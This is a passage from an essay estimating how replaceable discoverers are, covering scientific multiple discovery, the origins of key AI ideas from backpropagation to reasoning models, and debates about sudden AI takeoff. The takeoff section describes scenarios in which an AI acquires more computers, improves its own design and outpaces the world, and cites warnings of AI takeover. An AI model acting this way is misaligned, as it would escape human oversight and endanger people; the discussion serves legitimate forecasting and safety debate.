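These are the delays from losing the group that would have been first, and nobody can identify that group beforehand. Removing one of the 20 groups at random at the start would delay the discovery by an average of only 38 days, because 19 times out of 20 the removed group would not have been first. With two groups, the average delay would be 20 years.

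The calculation assumes that the groups are equally good, that they work independently and that their chance of success stays constant. All three assumptions can fail:

- One researcher may be much better than the rest. Suppose she would need 4 years on average, and ten others would need 40 years each. The first find still takes 2 years on average, but if she is the finder and disappears, the others need 4 more years, not 2.1. This is roughly Merton's picture of a genius.
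- The groups may share a mistake. If all 20 believe that a promising approach cannot work, they may be no better than one group, and the person who ignores the consensus is hard to replace.
- The problem may get easier as tools and knowledge accumulate. When one group is left with a 2.5 percent chance of success each year, the median wait is 28 years. If that chance doubles every five years, the median falls to about 11.

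The same model relates the delay to how often multiples occur. Once news of a discovery spreads, rivals usually stop, so a second discovery counts as independent only if it comes soon after the first. *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011), a blog post about mathematical proofs, treats this as the chance of another arrival within a fixed window. If the news takes a year to spread, the chance of a second independent discovery is 38 percent when 19 other groups remain and 2.5 percent when only one does. In a field where scientists often get scooped, losing a discoverer therefore probably causes only a short delay.

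### How often scientists get scooped

In 1966, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Of these, 63 percent said that someone else had published their result first at least once in their careers, and 1.2 percent said this had already happened on their current project. Clancy assumes that the current projects were half finished on average, and doubles the 1.2 percent to estimate a risk of about 2.5 percent per project.

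The best data come from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They normally submit a structure to the Protein Data Bank before publishing, and it stays confidential until the paper appears. This let the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein see when two teams had independently finished work on closely related proteins, including teams that were beaten to publication. In their 2020 working paper, which covers 1999 to 2017, this happened for 2.9 percent of proteins. In the Poisson model, that would mean an average of about 0.06 finders per structure.

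Patent disputes suggest an even lower rate. Until 2013, when two applicants claimed the same invention, the US patent office held a proceeding to decide who had invented it first. It issued 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014, or about 0.02 percent of the successful applications from the corresponding period. But this figure is likely too low, because many inventors who had lost a race probably never applied.

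Clancy uses the rates from academic papers to estimate how long it would take someone else to publish an abandoned idea. If a project takes a year and the risk of being scooped is 2 to 3 percent, the chance that nobody else would publish the idea in the next 20 years is 54 to 67 percent. If it takes two years, the chance is 74 to 82 percent. By these estimates, most scientific papers are in about the same position as the discovery with two groups.

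Most papers don't matter much, though, and important problems attract more people. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would receive, using only what was known before anyone began work on it. More teams worked on the structures with higher predicted citations. The most popular cluster of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on structures with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

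If an important idea has a 10 percent chance each year of being discovered by someone else, the chance that nobody finds it in 20 years is only 12 percent. The 10 percent is Clancy's illustration, not a measurement, but he is probably right that the main discoveries depend much less on individuals than the details do. He makes an exception for ideas whose importance nobody recognises in advance. Few people look for them, so if one researcher gives up, decades may pass before another comes along. X-rays and penicillin both fit this description.

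Hill and Stein also found that scooped papers got only about 20 percent fewer citations than the papers that beat them, so the runner-up's work is evidently not wasted. Merton had argued that a second discovery helps confirm the first and makes other scientists less likely to overlook it.

Wars and political divisions show what happens when scientists can't learn of each other's results. After the First World War broke out, citations to work from the enemy side fell by 85 percent relative to their pre-war share. The topics of the two sides' papers grew further apart each year until the end of the war, whereas both sides should have kept making the same discoveries separately if most ideas had been within reach of either. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole areas that Americans had barely explored. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem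 for 20 years, and a Soviet colleague knew of a large body of work on such problems. These cases are evidence against a strong version of the view that discoveries are inevitable, but they don't show how many major discoveries one side lacked.

### What happened when scientists died or lost their posts

Sudden deaths of leading scientists offer indirect evidence of how much discoveries depend on individuals. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) compared the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died early and unexpectedly with similar co-authors of eminent scientists who had lived. After a death, the co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5 to 8 percent and did not recover. The losses were largest for co-authors who had worked on topics similar to those of the scientist who died, so they probably missed that scientist's ideas more than access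 to money or equipment.

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) then compared the subfields of 452 stars who died while still active with similar subfields whose stars survived. Former collaborators published about 21 percent fewer papers in the affected subfields, but scientists who had never worked with the star published about 9 percent more. These newcomers drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. A leading scientist can apparently also hold a field back, because outsiders hesitate to challenge the star's approach or because the star's allies make it hard for outsiders to enter.

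This is evidence that fields can replace their leaders, but it doesn't show that someone else would have made any given discovery. The star scientists had mostly done the work that made them famous before they died. Publication counts also can't show whether a dead scientist would have had an idea that nobody has had since.

The Nazi government created a larger shock when it dismissed more than 1,000 academics from German universities in 1933 and 1934, most of them because they were Jewish. In *Peer Effects in Science* (2012), Fabian Waldinger compared physicists, chemists and mathematicians who had lost colleagues with those in departments that had lost nobody. He found no effect on the productivity of those who stayed, even when the dismissed colleagues were outstanding. Together with the evidence from the deaths of star scientists, this suggests that scientists depend much more on their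 coauthors than on other colleagues in their department.

In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared how the dismissals and the Allied bombing of university buildings affected departments' output. Losing 10 percent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss lasted for decades. A 10 percent loss of buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. Dismissing star scientists was especially damaging.

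But many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so Göttingen's loss was not necessarily a loss to science. Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2014) found that US patenting rose by 31 percent in the areas of chemistry where German Jewish émigrés had worked. The expulsions therefore show that a good scientist is hard for one institution to replace, but they are much weaker evidence of what would have happened if these people had stopped doing science.

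### Larger teams and the rising cost of ideas

Much of the evidence for lone discoverers comes from periods when scientists mostly worked alone. Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi (2007) found that the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5 between 1955 and 2000. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones attributes this trend to the growth of knowledge. New researchers have more to learn before they can add to what is known, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and rely on each other. Each decade, the age at first invention among US inventors rose by about 0.6 years and team size by about 17 percent.

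If a field has ten times as many scientists as it had a century ago but has also split into twenty specialities, fewer people are in a position to make any particular discovery. Counting everyone in the field would then exaggerate how replaceable each scientist is, and so underestimate how long a discovery would be delayed without the person who made it.

Small groups may still produce more of the ideas that change a field's direction. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) used the disruption index to analyse more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Smaller teams scored higher on average, while larger ones more often developed existing ideas. The index has the weaknesses already described, and teams may choose their size to suit the problem. Even if the finding is right, a small team can be easy to replace, because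 several other small teams may be pursuing the same idea.

The total effort behind each advance has grown too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity by

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but keeping up that pace in the 2010s took more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. Each researcher's productivity had therefore fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level. Across the US economy, research productivity has halved about every 13 years.

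The typical researcher has clearly become less essential to steady progress like that of computer chips, because each one now contributes a much smaller share of it. But Bloom and colleagues measured averages over cumulative research. They did not test whether the occasional breakthrough also needs 18 times as many people or still needs one person with an unusual idea.

### Mendel and general relativity

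Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, after years of crossing pea plants and counting the offspring, but hardly anyone noticed. In 1900, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak reported similar results within a few months of each other. The anthropologist Alfred Kroeber claimed that genetics "was discovered in 1900 because it could have been discovered only then" (quoted in Simonton).

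Kroeber cannot be right about "only then", since Mendel had made the discovery 34 years earlier. His claim about 1900 is better supported. Biologists by then knew much more about cells and chromosomes, and more of them were running experiments on heredity. If the four discoveries had been spread at random across those 35 years, the chance of at least three occurring in the same year would have been about 0.3 percent. The discovery had almost certainly become more likely, although Correns and Tschermak also rushed to publish once they saw de Vries's work. Historians doubt that Tschermak fully understood the laws, so even this famous case of multiple discovery may have had fewer than four discoverers.

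Mendel was far ahead of his contemporaries but had little effect on when genetics began. Without him, it would probably still have started in 1900 or soon after, although his paper did help later researchers interpret their results. A discoverer can therefore be decades ahead and have almost no effect on timing if nobody takes up the idea. Merton similarly objected that a discovery does not become part of science merely because somebody has made it.

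General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is the best candidate for a discovery that would have come much later without the person who made it. Others were close to special relativity in 1905, and Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré already had much of the mathematics. But few physicists thought it urgent to extend the theory to gravity and accelerated motion, the problem Einstein worked on for most of the next decade. According to his collaborator Leopold Infeld, Einstein believed that special relativity had been ripe for discovery but general relativity had not.

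The mathematician David Hilbert took up the problem of general relativity after Einstein lectured on it in Göttingen in the summer of 1915. He presented his own version of the theory on 20 November, five days before Einstein presented the final equations. General relativity can look like a multiple discovery from these dates alone. Hilbert could perhaps have finished the theory if Einstein had died that autumn, but we can't infer from this what he would have done if Einstein had died in 1906.

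A better rival is Gunnar Nordström, a Finnish physicist who published a different relativistic theory of gravity before the war. It predicted that gravity would not bend light and failed to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit known since 1859, so someone would eventually have had to replace it. Physicists later derived Einstein's equations another way, by working out how a particle that carries gravity would have to behave, but they knew what answer they were looking for.

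Ione reports that believers in multiple discovery think others would have made all of Einstein's discoveries without him, though it might have taken longer and required more people. For general relativity, the delay could easily have been several decades, since hardly any other group was working on the problem in 1907. It might have been shorter if astronomers had taken a renewed interest in Mercury's orbit, or if measurements of starlight during an eclipse had contradicted Nordström's theory of gravity.

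## Who found the main ideas behind today's AI, and how close were others?

Most of the main ideas behind today's AI had several people close to finding them, which makes them more like calculus than general relativity. This section compares five such ideas, namely backpropagation, image recognition on graphics chips, the Transformer, scaling laws and reasoning models. Any such selection relies on hindsight. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, for example, lists the multi-layer network (1967), modern deep learning (2010) and the Transformer (2017) among its landmarks, but not backpropagation or scaling laws.

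The date of the nearest rival's work helps in estimating how much later an idea would have arrived without the famous team. If a rival had already published the idea independently, losing that team would not have delayed it, though the field might have taken longer to notice it. If the rival came later and had seen the first result, the gap measures only how long copying took, and independent discovery would probably have taken longer. The estimates here are therefore judgements with wide ranges.

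### Backpropagation

To reduce a network's error, a training algorithm needs to know how each weight affects it. The crude method is to nudge one weight at a time and rerun the network, which takes a million extra runs for a million weights. Backpropagation runs the network forwards once, then works back from the output layer by layer, using the chain rule of calculus. This gives the effect of every weight for about the cost of a few runs. Each weight w then changes by

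Δw = −ε × ∂E/∂w,

where E is the error, ∂E/∂w is how fast the error changes with that weight, and ε sets the size of the step.

Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) used the method in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* to train a network on 100 of 104 facts about who was related to whom in two families with the same structure, one English and one Italian. The network got the other four right. Some of its internal units had come to represent nationality and generation, although nobody had labelled either.

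Control theorists had derived the basics of the method by the early 1960s, and Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in 1970, in a Finnish master's thesis on rounding errors. Paul Werbos worked out a version for neural networks in about 1971, as a graduate student at Harvard. By his account, his committee first doubted that it would work and later called it too trivial for a doctorate. He graduated in 1974 after using it to forecast political trends, and published its application to neural networks in 1982. David Rumelhart rediscovered the method that year without knowing of Linnainmaa's or Werbos's work.

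Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged that David Parker and Yann LeCun had independently found variants of backpropagation, and LeCun had published his in 1985. Losing Rumelhart's 1986 team would therefore probably have delayed the method's adoption by less than two years. Cai and Yuan (2020) report in *Who Invented Backpropagation?* that Geoffrey Hinton denies having invented it.

A much longer delay came before any of this. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff spent years in the 1960s trying to train networks with two layers. Their artificial neurons switched abruptly between two values, as biologists believed real ones did, but the chain rule needs a smooth slope. Nearly everyone in the field made the same mistake. An earlier discovery might not have helped much, though, because computing was still too expensive. Schmidhuber (2022) estimates in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*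 that it became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985.

### Image recognition on graphics chips

A convolutional network looks for the same small patterns all over an image. This takes a huge number of simple, similar calculations, and graphics chips can do many of them at once. Training on these chips was fast enough for researchers to use much larger networks.

In February 2011, *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described convolutional networks trained this way at IDSIA, a Swiss laboratory. The more famous result came on 30 September 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet. The contest required sorting photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet's top five guesses missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up.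 AlexNet had 60 million parameters and ran on two gaming graphics cards.

Kunihiko Fukushima had introduced the basic convolutional design in 1979, and LeCun's team had been improving it since 1989. Researchers had already run such networks on graphics chips in 2006, 2009 and 2010, according to *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?*, although their programs were less flexible.

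The Swiss network, DanNet, won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, according to Schmidhuber, who led the group and concedes that his history may seem to involve a conflict of interest. In February 2012, Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber claimed in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* that their networks could match people at recognising handwritten digits and traffic signs. LeCun's team was close too. Schmidhuber told SwissCognitive (2021) that it came second to DanNet in a traffic-sign contest in August 2011, though with about three times the error.

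The AlexNet paper cited the Swiss work and showed that the method also worked on a much larger and more varied collection of photographs, in a contest that the whole field of computer vision followed. Without AlexNet, somebody would probably have done the same within six months to two years. The collection, ImageNet, may have been harder to replace, because Fei-Fei Li's team had built it by labelling millions of photographs when most researchers were working on algorithms.

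### Attention and the Transformer

Early neural translation systems squeezed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers before translating it, and they did badly on long sentences. Attention let the system look back at the original words and decide which ones mattered for the next word of the translation. In the form the Transformer uses, each word has a "key" k and a "value" v, both lists of numbers. The word the system is processing has a "query" q, and

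- weight on word i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / (sum of exp(q·k_j / √d) over all words j)
- output = sum of (weight on word i × v_i),

where d is the length of the query. A word whose key matches the query gets a large weight.

Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a translation method that used attention in September 2014. Within two months, groups at Facebook and DeepMind had separately described networks that used a similar kind of matching to look things up in a memory, so at least three groups were near this idea.

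In their system, attention assisted a recurrent network, which had to read the words in order. In June 2017, eight researchers at Google removed the recurrence and relied on attention, with ordinary network layers in between. Their design, the Transformer, could process all the words of a training text at once, which suited graphics chips. Most of its other parts were recent but familiar. For example, its shortcut connections between layers came from ResNet (December 2015), which Schmidhuber describes as a version of the Highway Network that his group had published seven months earlier.

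Five weeks before the Transformer paper, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation system that also did without recurrence, but its design was different, combining attention with convolutions. On a standard English–German test, the Transformer scored 28.4 and the best combination of Facebook's models scored 26.4. The closest earlier work on replacing recurrence with attention, like the Transformer, came from Google, and one of its authors, Jakob Uszkoreit, later helped write the Transformer paper.

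Schmidhuber dates a kind of Transformer to his own work of March 1991. His system lacked the exponential weighting in the formula above. Without that weighting, a network can add each new word's key and value to a single fixed-size table without using the earlier words again. His system is an ancestor of some current designs, but it lacks one of the Transformer's main strengths, which is keeping every earlier word available.

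### Scaling laws

A scaling law predicts how much a model's error will fall as developers add compute, data or parameters. It is mainly useful for financial decisions, because a laboratory can train a few small models, fit a curve to their errors and estimate how well a model a thousand times more expensive would perform before paying for it.

Joel Hestness and eight colleagues at Baidu, the Chinese search company, published such curves in December 2017 for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld and three colleagues showed how to predict error from model size and dataset size together. The best-known paper, by Jared Kaplan and nine colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, followed in January 2020. It covered Transformers over a much wider range of sizes and gave a rule for allocating a compute budget.

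That rule led researchers to build networks too large for their training data. Jordan Hoffmann and 21 colleagues at DeepMind corrected it more than two years later, in the Chinchilla paper of March 2022, after training over 400 models. Their 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which had used about the same compute but only 300 billion tokens.

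The original paper contained a clue to the mistake, since Kaplan's team noticed that two of its trends would contradict each other at larger sizes. But GPT-3, Gopher and a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia all used roughly 300 billion training tokens, so several well-funded laboratories evidently made the same mistake.

The basic regularity didn't depend on Kaplan's team, and without them a version for large Transformers would probably have come within a year. The Chinchilla correction is harder to judge because no other group is known to have been about to publish it, though any laboratory with the money for a few hundred training runs could have found it. Without the Chinchilla team, it seems likely that the correction would have come six months to two years later.

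### Reasoning models

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. On 20 January 2025, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI released comparable models, R1 and Kimi k1.5.

DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it used in February 2024, seven months before o1. The model produces a group of answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

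advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

It then makes the steps in better-than-average answers more likely and the steps in worse ones less likely. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied this method to a base model without first showing it worked examples. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent.

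Moonshot found a similarly simple recipe. Neither company used the elaborate search procedures or step-by-step graders that many outsiders had guessed were behind o1. The simplicity suggests that others would have found the recipe soon.

But the 130-day gap probably understates how long independent discovery would have taken. OpenAI hid the model's full reasoning, but it had announced that large-scale reinforcement learning worked and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. Its competitors no longer had to wonder whether the approach was worth the money. OpenAI had also been working on it long before the release, and the press reported a secret project on mathematical reasoning in November 2023. Without o1, competitors would probably have needed another 6 to 18 months to build a comparable model.

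### The near-rivals compared

| Idea | Best-known publication | Authors | Nearest rival | Gap | Estimated delay without the best-known team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | October 1986 | 3 | LeCun, 1985 | Rival about a year earlier | 0 to 2 years |
| Image recognition on graphics chips | AlexNet, September 2012 | 3 | Cireşan and colleagues, February 2011 | Rival 20 months earlier | 6 months to 2 years |
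| Transformer | June 2017 | 8 | Gehring and colleagues, May 2017 (different design) | Rival 5 weeks earlier | 1 to 4 years |
| Scaling laws | Kaplan, January 2020 | 10 | Rosenfeld and colleagues, September 2019 | Rival 4 months earlier | 0 to 1 year |
| Chinchilla correction | March 2022 | 22 | None known | Unknown | 6 months to 2 years |
| Reasoning models | o1, September 2024 | More than 100 credited | DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025 | Rivals 4 months later | 6 to 18 months |

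In four of the five cases, the nearest rival published before the team that became famous. The estimate is most certain for backpropagation, because two other people are known to have found the method, and least certain for the Transformer, because it depends on how good the next-best design would have been.

The table, like the lists of multiple discoveries, leaves out ideas that nobody had, so it can't show that progress in AI never depends on one particular person.

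### Was the Transformer replaceable?

Another team might have found the Transformer a little later, or a different design might have done the same job. The best evidence on alternative designs comes from state-space models, which process a text by updating a summary of fixed size. In the simplest version,

- h_t = A × h_(t−1) + B × x_t
- y_t = C × h_t,

where x_t is the token at step t, h_t is the summary, y_t is the output, and training determines A, B and C. This looks like an old recurrent network, but the update is linear, so a computer can calculate all the steps of a training text in parallel. The older LSTM's update is not linear, so it has to go one step at a time. State-space models therefore share the Transformer's great practical advantage in training. They are also cheaper on long texts. Doubling the length doubles their work, whereas it quadruples the work of attention.

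Albert Gu and colleagues introduced an influential state-space design, S4, in 2021. In December 2023, Gu and Tri Dao published Mamba, in which the update to the model's memory depends on the current token, so the model can keep some information and discard the rest. They reported that a Mamba model with 3 billion parameters matched Transformers twice its size at language modeling.

A fixed-size summary can hold only a limited amount of detail. A model that relies on one will run out of room if it has to repeat a long enough list of random telephone numbers, while a Transformer can look back at the list. Nvidia researchers found this weakness in 2024 when they compared 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same data. Pure Mamba models matched the Transformer on many tasks but did worse at copying and at learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with attention in about 7 percent of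 its layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points.

Later results have mostly been similar. Moonshot's Kimi Linear (October 2025) uses three layers of a more efficient, fixed-memory kind of attention for each layer of full attention. Moonshot reported that the model outperformed one that used only full attention and was trained by the same recipe. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 (February 2026) uses the same three-to-one ratio in a far larger model. Researchers have also returned to the LSTM. In 2025, a group in Austria tested a redesigned version, xLSTM, at up to 7 billion parameters and found that it scaled at least as well as Transformers in typical uses.

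These results suggest that a model doesn't need full attention in every layer, as the Transformer has. Removing attention entirely seems much harder, at least for tasks that require exact recall. But attention dates from 2014, and several other researchers came close to discovering it, so the part that looks hardest to replace depended least on the eight researchers who introduced the Transformer in 2017.

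It is less clear when a good substitute would have arrived. S4 came four years after the Transformer, and Mamba came more than six years after it. Their designers could use datasets, training recipes and chip software that others had developed for Transformers. But the Transformer's success also drew people away from alternatives. Without it, thousands of researchers would have been looking for a design that trained in parallel, and Facebook already had one. Adding more attention layers to Facebook's system would have been an obvious experiment. The most likely delay is therefore one or two years, though four is possible.

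The Transformer was enormously more efficient than the LSTM, the design it replaced. But that gain overstates how much the field would have lost without the Transformer, because researchers would soon have moved on from the LSTM of 2017.

### Finding an idea and backing it

Werbos had worked out backpropagation more than a decade before it became popular, but he couldn't find a backer. He took it to Marvin Minsky, one of the most influential people in AI, who thought nobody would believe two non-biologists who said that neurons were not all-or-nothing devices.

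Even Hinton was slow to support backpropagation. When Rumelhart explained it to him in 1982, Hinton argued that it would get stuck in poor solutions, and he kept working on a rival method, the Boltzmann machine. He later recalled that when he finally wanted to try backpropagation, no one in his research group would write the program, so he wrote it himself over a weekend. The idea was available to all of them, but hardly anyone thought it was worth trying.

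Betting on scaling was much more expensive. Xataka, a Spanish technology site, credits Sutskever with the idea that ever more parameters, data and compute would produce huge leaps in ability, and says this strategy led to the GPT models. It offers no evidence that the idea was his, and the claim is doubtful if taken literally. Hestness and colleagues had published their curves before the first GPT model existed. Dario Amodei, then also at OpenAI, had held a similar view for years, partly because of what he saw while working on speech recognition at Baidu.

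Sutskever has a stronger case as a backer of the idea. He urged Krizhevsky to attempt ImageNet and co-wrote the first three GPT papers. As OpenAI's chief scientist, he could influence how the company used its compute. Google had invented the Transformer and had more chips and money than OpenAI, yet OpenAI trained GPT-3 before Google trained a similar model.

The sizes of language models give a rough idea of how much OpenAI's bet sped up progress. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019. A year later, the largest comparable model was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion, about 11 times as many. At that growth rate, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion around February 2021. OpenAI reached it in May 2020, nine months ahead of the trend. After GPT-3, Huawei took 11 months to announce a model of similar size, and AI21 Labs took about 14.

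Both figures probably understate what the bet contributed, because OpenAI's GPT-2 had helped start the race that set the trend, and Huawei and AI21 already knew that GPT-3 worked. One to three years seems a reasonable estimate of the delay without OpenAI. That is at least as long as the estimates for most of the ideas in the table, which supports the view that the willingness to scale was sometimes scarcer than the ideas.

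That doesn't mean one person was essential. Alec Radford led the work on the first GPT models, Amodei and Kaplan supplied much of the evidence that larger models would be better, and Sam Altman secured a billion dollars from Microsoft in 2019. We can't tell from the public record whether losing Sutskever alone would have delayed OpenAI by some months or changed its priorities altogether.

Looking only at the ideas that succeeded can also make conviction seem more important than it is. Hinton was as committed to Boltzmann machines as Sutskever was to scale, and kept working on them and related models for many years after 1986, but today's language models don't use them.

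## Could one insight put a person or small group decisively ahead?

A discoverer might gain a lasting lead even if someone else would soon have had the same idea. If a rival would have had it six months later, the lead depends on how much the discoverer can do in those six months. Some people think an AI built on the right idea could get so far ahead in that time, on so little hardware, that nobody would ever catch up. Others expect several rivals to be close behind, as they were after OpenAI released o1.

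### The case for a sudden lead

In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to go from unremarkable to far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours. His case was roughly this:

1. Intelligence depends more on the design of a mind than on how much it knows. A human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and is built in much the same way, but chimpanzees have no science.
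2. A few insights about design may therefore be all that separates a weak AI from a very powerful one.
3. An AI that had them could quickly get hold of more computers and start improving its own design.
4. Rivals could not catch up by borrowing parts of it, because AIs with different designs can't easily share what they have learned.

Conclusion: the first project to find the last insight could end up more capable than the rest of the world combined.

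*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) describes an older scenario in which a small team with very little compute builds a "brain in a box in a basement". Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, thinks that language models won't become AGI but that something like this scenario is still likely.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, which he thinks runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The algorithm has to be simple enough for a fairly small genome to specify, and people have invented computers and started companies with the same brain design that evolved for foraging. Nobody has found the algorithm yet, but Byrnes expects someone will, probably after researchers have spent years playing with small models and publishing the results.

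He also expects the algorithm to need very little compute. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run a human-level AI at human speed, and even to train it from scratch. Such a card can do about 10^14 FLOP per second in practice, or 3 × 10^21 in a year. A large laboratory's training run uses about 10^26, so to match that run with a year on one card, Byrnes's algorithm would have to be about 30,000 times more efficient, a bit more than the 22,000-fold gain estimated for the whole field from 2012 to 2023.

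But his scenario doesn't depend on the gaming card. A common rough estimate is that a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, which comes to about 3 × 10^23 over the first ten years of life. Renting chips for that much computation costs a few hundred thousand dollars. If an algorithm as efficient as the brain's exists, a small company could afford to train it.

Byrnes argues that the jump would be sudden because early versions would look useless. Language models were useful long before they could reason well because they imitate human writing, but an AI that had to work everything out for itself might do nothing impressive until its algorithm was nearly right. Byrnes guesses that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate an AI that seems irrelevant from one that is far better than people at nearly everything.

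The programmer John Carmack, who wrote much of the code for the games Doom and Quake, has made similar claims about how little is left to find. In 2022, when he founded the AGI company Keen Technologies, he told podcaster Lex Fridman that the program for AGI would probably be tens of thousands of lines long, short enough for one person to write. The following year, he said that fewer than six key insights were probably missing and that each would fit on the back of an envelope.

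Carmack is probably right about the length of the program. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, which reproduces the smallest version of GPT-2, defines the model in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. But the training also requires a large collection of text and about four days on eight data-centre chips. The length of a program is also a poor guide to how hard it was to find, since nobody managed to write those 600 lines in 1990.

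An idea simple enough for one person to find is also easy to copy. Someone could memorize an insight that fits on an envelope and take it to another group. Byrnes and Carmack therefore have a stronger case that a small group could reach AGI first than that it would stay ahead, unless its AI advanced so far in the meantime that copying no longer mattered.

### The case against

Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher before becoming an economist, thought Yudkowsky overrated design. In his view, a capable mind needs a huge stock of knowledge and many specialised skills, and no small team can produce them all alone. He also expected AI to advance mostly in small steps, and later supported this view with the evidence from citations.

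Hanson made the point with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors to fund a set of tools that it will use to build better tools. It plans to sell nothing until it is far enough ahead to take over much of the economy. Hanson thought any sensible investor would laugh at this, and asked why an AI project with the same plan should be more believable.

UberTool also had a real-world precedent. In the 1960s, Douglas Engelbart's laboratory in California set out to improve its own ability to improve things, and it developed the computer mouse and an early form of hypertext. Others adopted the inventions, and the laboratory never got far ahead of the world. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse does very little to improve its user's thinking, whereas an AI would be improving the thinking it used to do the work.

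The AI of the last few years doesn't fully fit either of their views. Language models owe much of their ability to enormous amounts of human writing, and large companies built them with a great deal of compute, which is closer to what Hanson expected. But Hanson also had hopes for Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense facts by hand, and a simple general learning method has done far better.

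Paul Christiano, who led early work at OpenAI on training language models from human feedback, made a more general argument in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He reasoned that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one. If many people are trying, and the slightly worse version is nearly as useful, it will already have changed the world by the time the better one arrives, so the builder of the better one will be getting ahead of rivals who are already strong.

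Christiano also responded to the example of chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting for scientific ability, so a small change in what it selected for could make a very large difference to that ability. AI developers, by contrast, try to make every system as useful as they can, so they would soon make any easy improvement of that size.

A gradual approach to AGI could still be very quick. Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. By November 2026 he was warning of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #194*. Christiano's argument is about the gap between competitors, who could all be moving extremely fast.

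Byrnes and Christiano disagree mainly about whether a slightly worse version would be useful. So far, AI progress has fit Christiano's view better. The Transformer beat Facebook's best translation system by two points, and each GPT model was a visible improvement on the last. But these were all language models, which Byrnes accepts improved gradually.

Critics also ask why nobody has found Byrnes's algorithm already, if it is so simple and would be worth so much money. He concedes that profitable ideas rarely go unnoticed for years, but says it does happen. His examples include wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. These simple ideas did arrive late, but few people were working full-time on suitcases, while tens of thousands of researchers are trying to improve AI. Most of those researchers now work on language models, however, and might miss an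 idea in another area.

Yann LeCun rejects the idea that there is a secret to find. He agrees with Byrnes that language models are not the way to AGI, but he told Fridman in March 2024 that the arrival of AGI is "not going to be an event". He thinks machines will need to learn from video, remember, reason and plan. He expects researchers to make gradual progress on each over many years, so no laboratory would win suddenly.

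This is a prediction more than an argument. A technology that needs several new parts can still start working suddenly when somebody supplies the last one. But LeCun's list makes a lasting lead less likely, because different groups would probably develop the parts, and whoever finished first would depend on work that others already understood.

### Sudden jumps in past technologies

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, looked for cases in which a technology suddenly got much better, and measured each jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it was worth. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the researchers found ten events in 37 trends that were clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and five that were clearly worth between ten and a hundred years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020)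 lists a total of 53 events that were smaller or less certain than the top ten.

The ten large jumps are below. The causes in the last column are a rough classification based on the history of each event.

| Event | What jumped | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of buildings | Much larger project |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | Much larger project |
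| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a message across the Atlantic | New technology completed its first crossing |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-word message across the Atlantic | Better cable |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | Much larger project |
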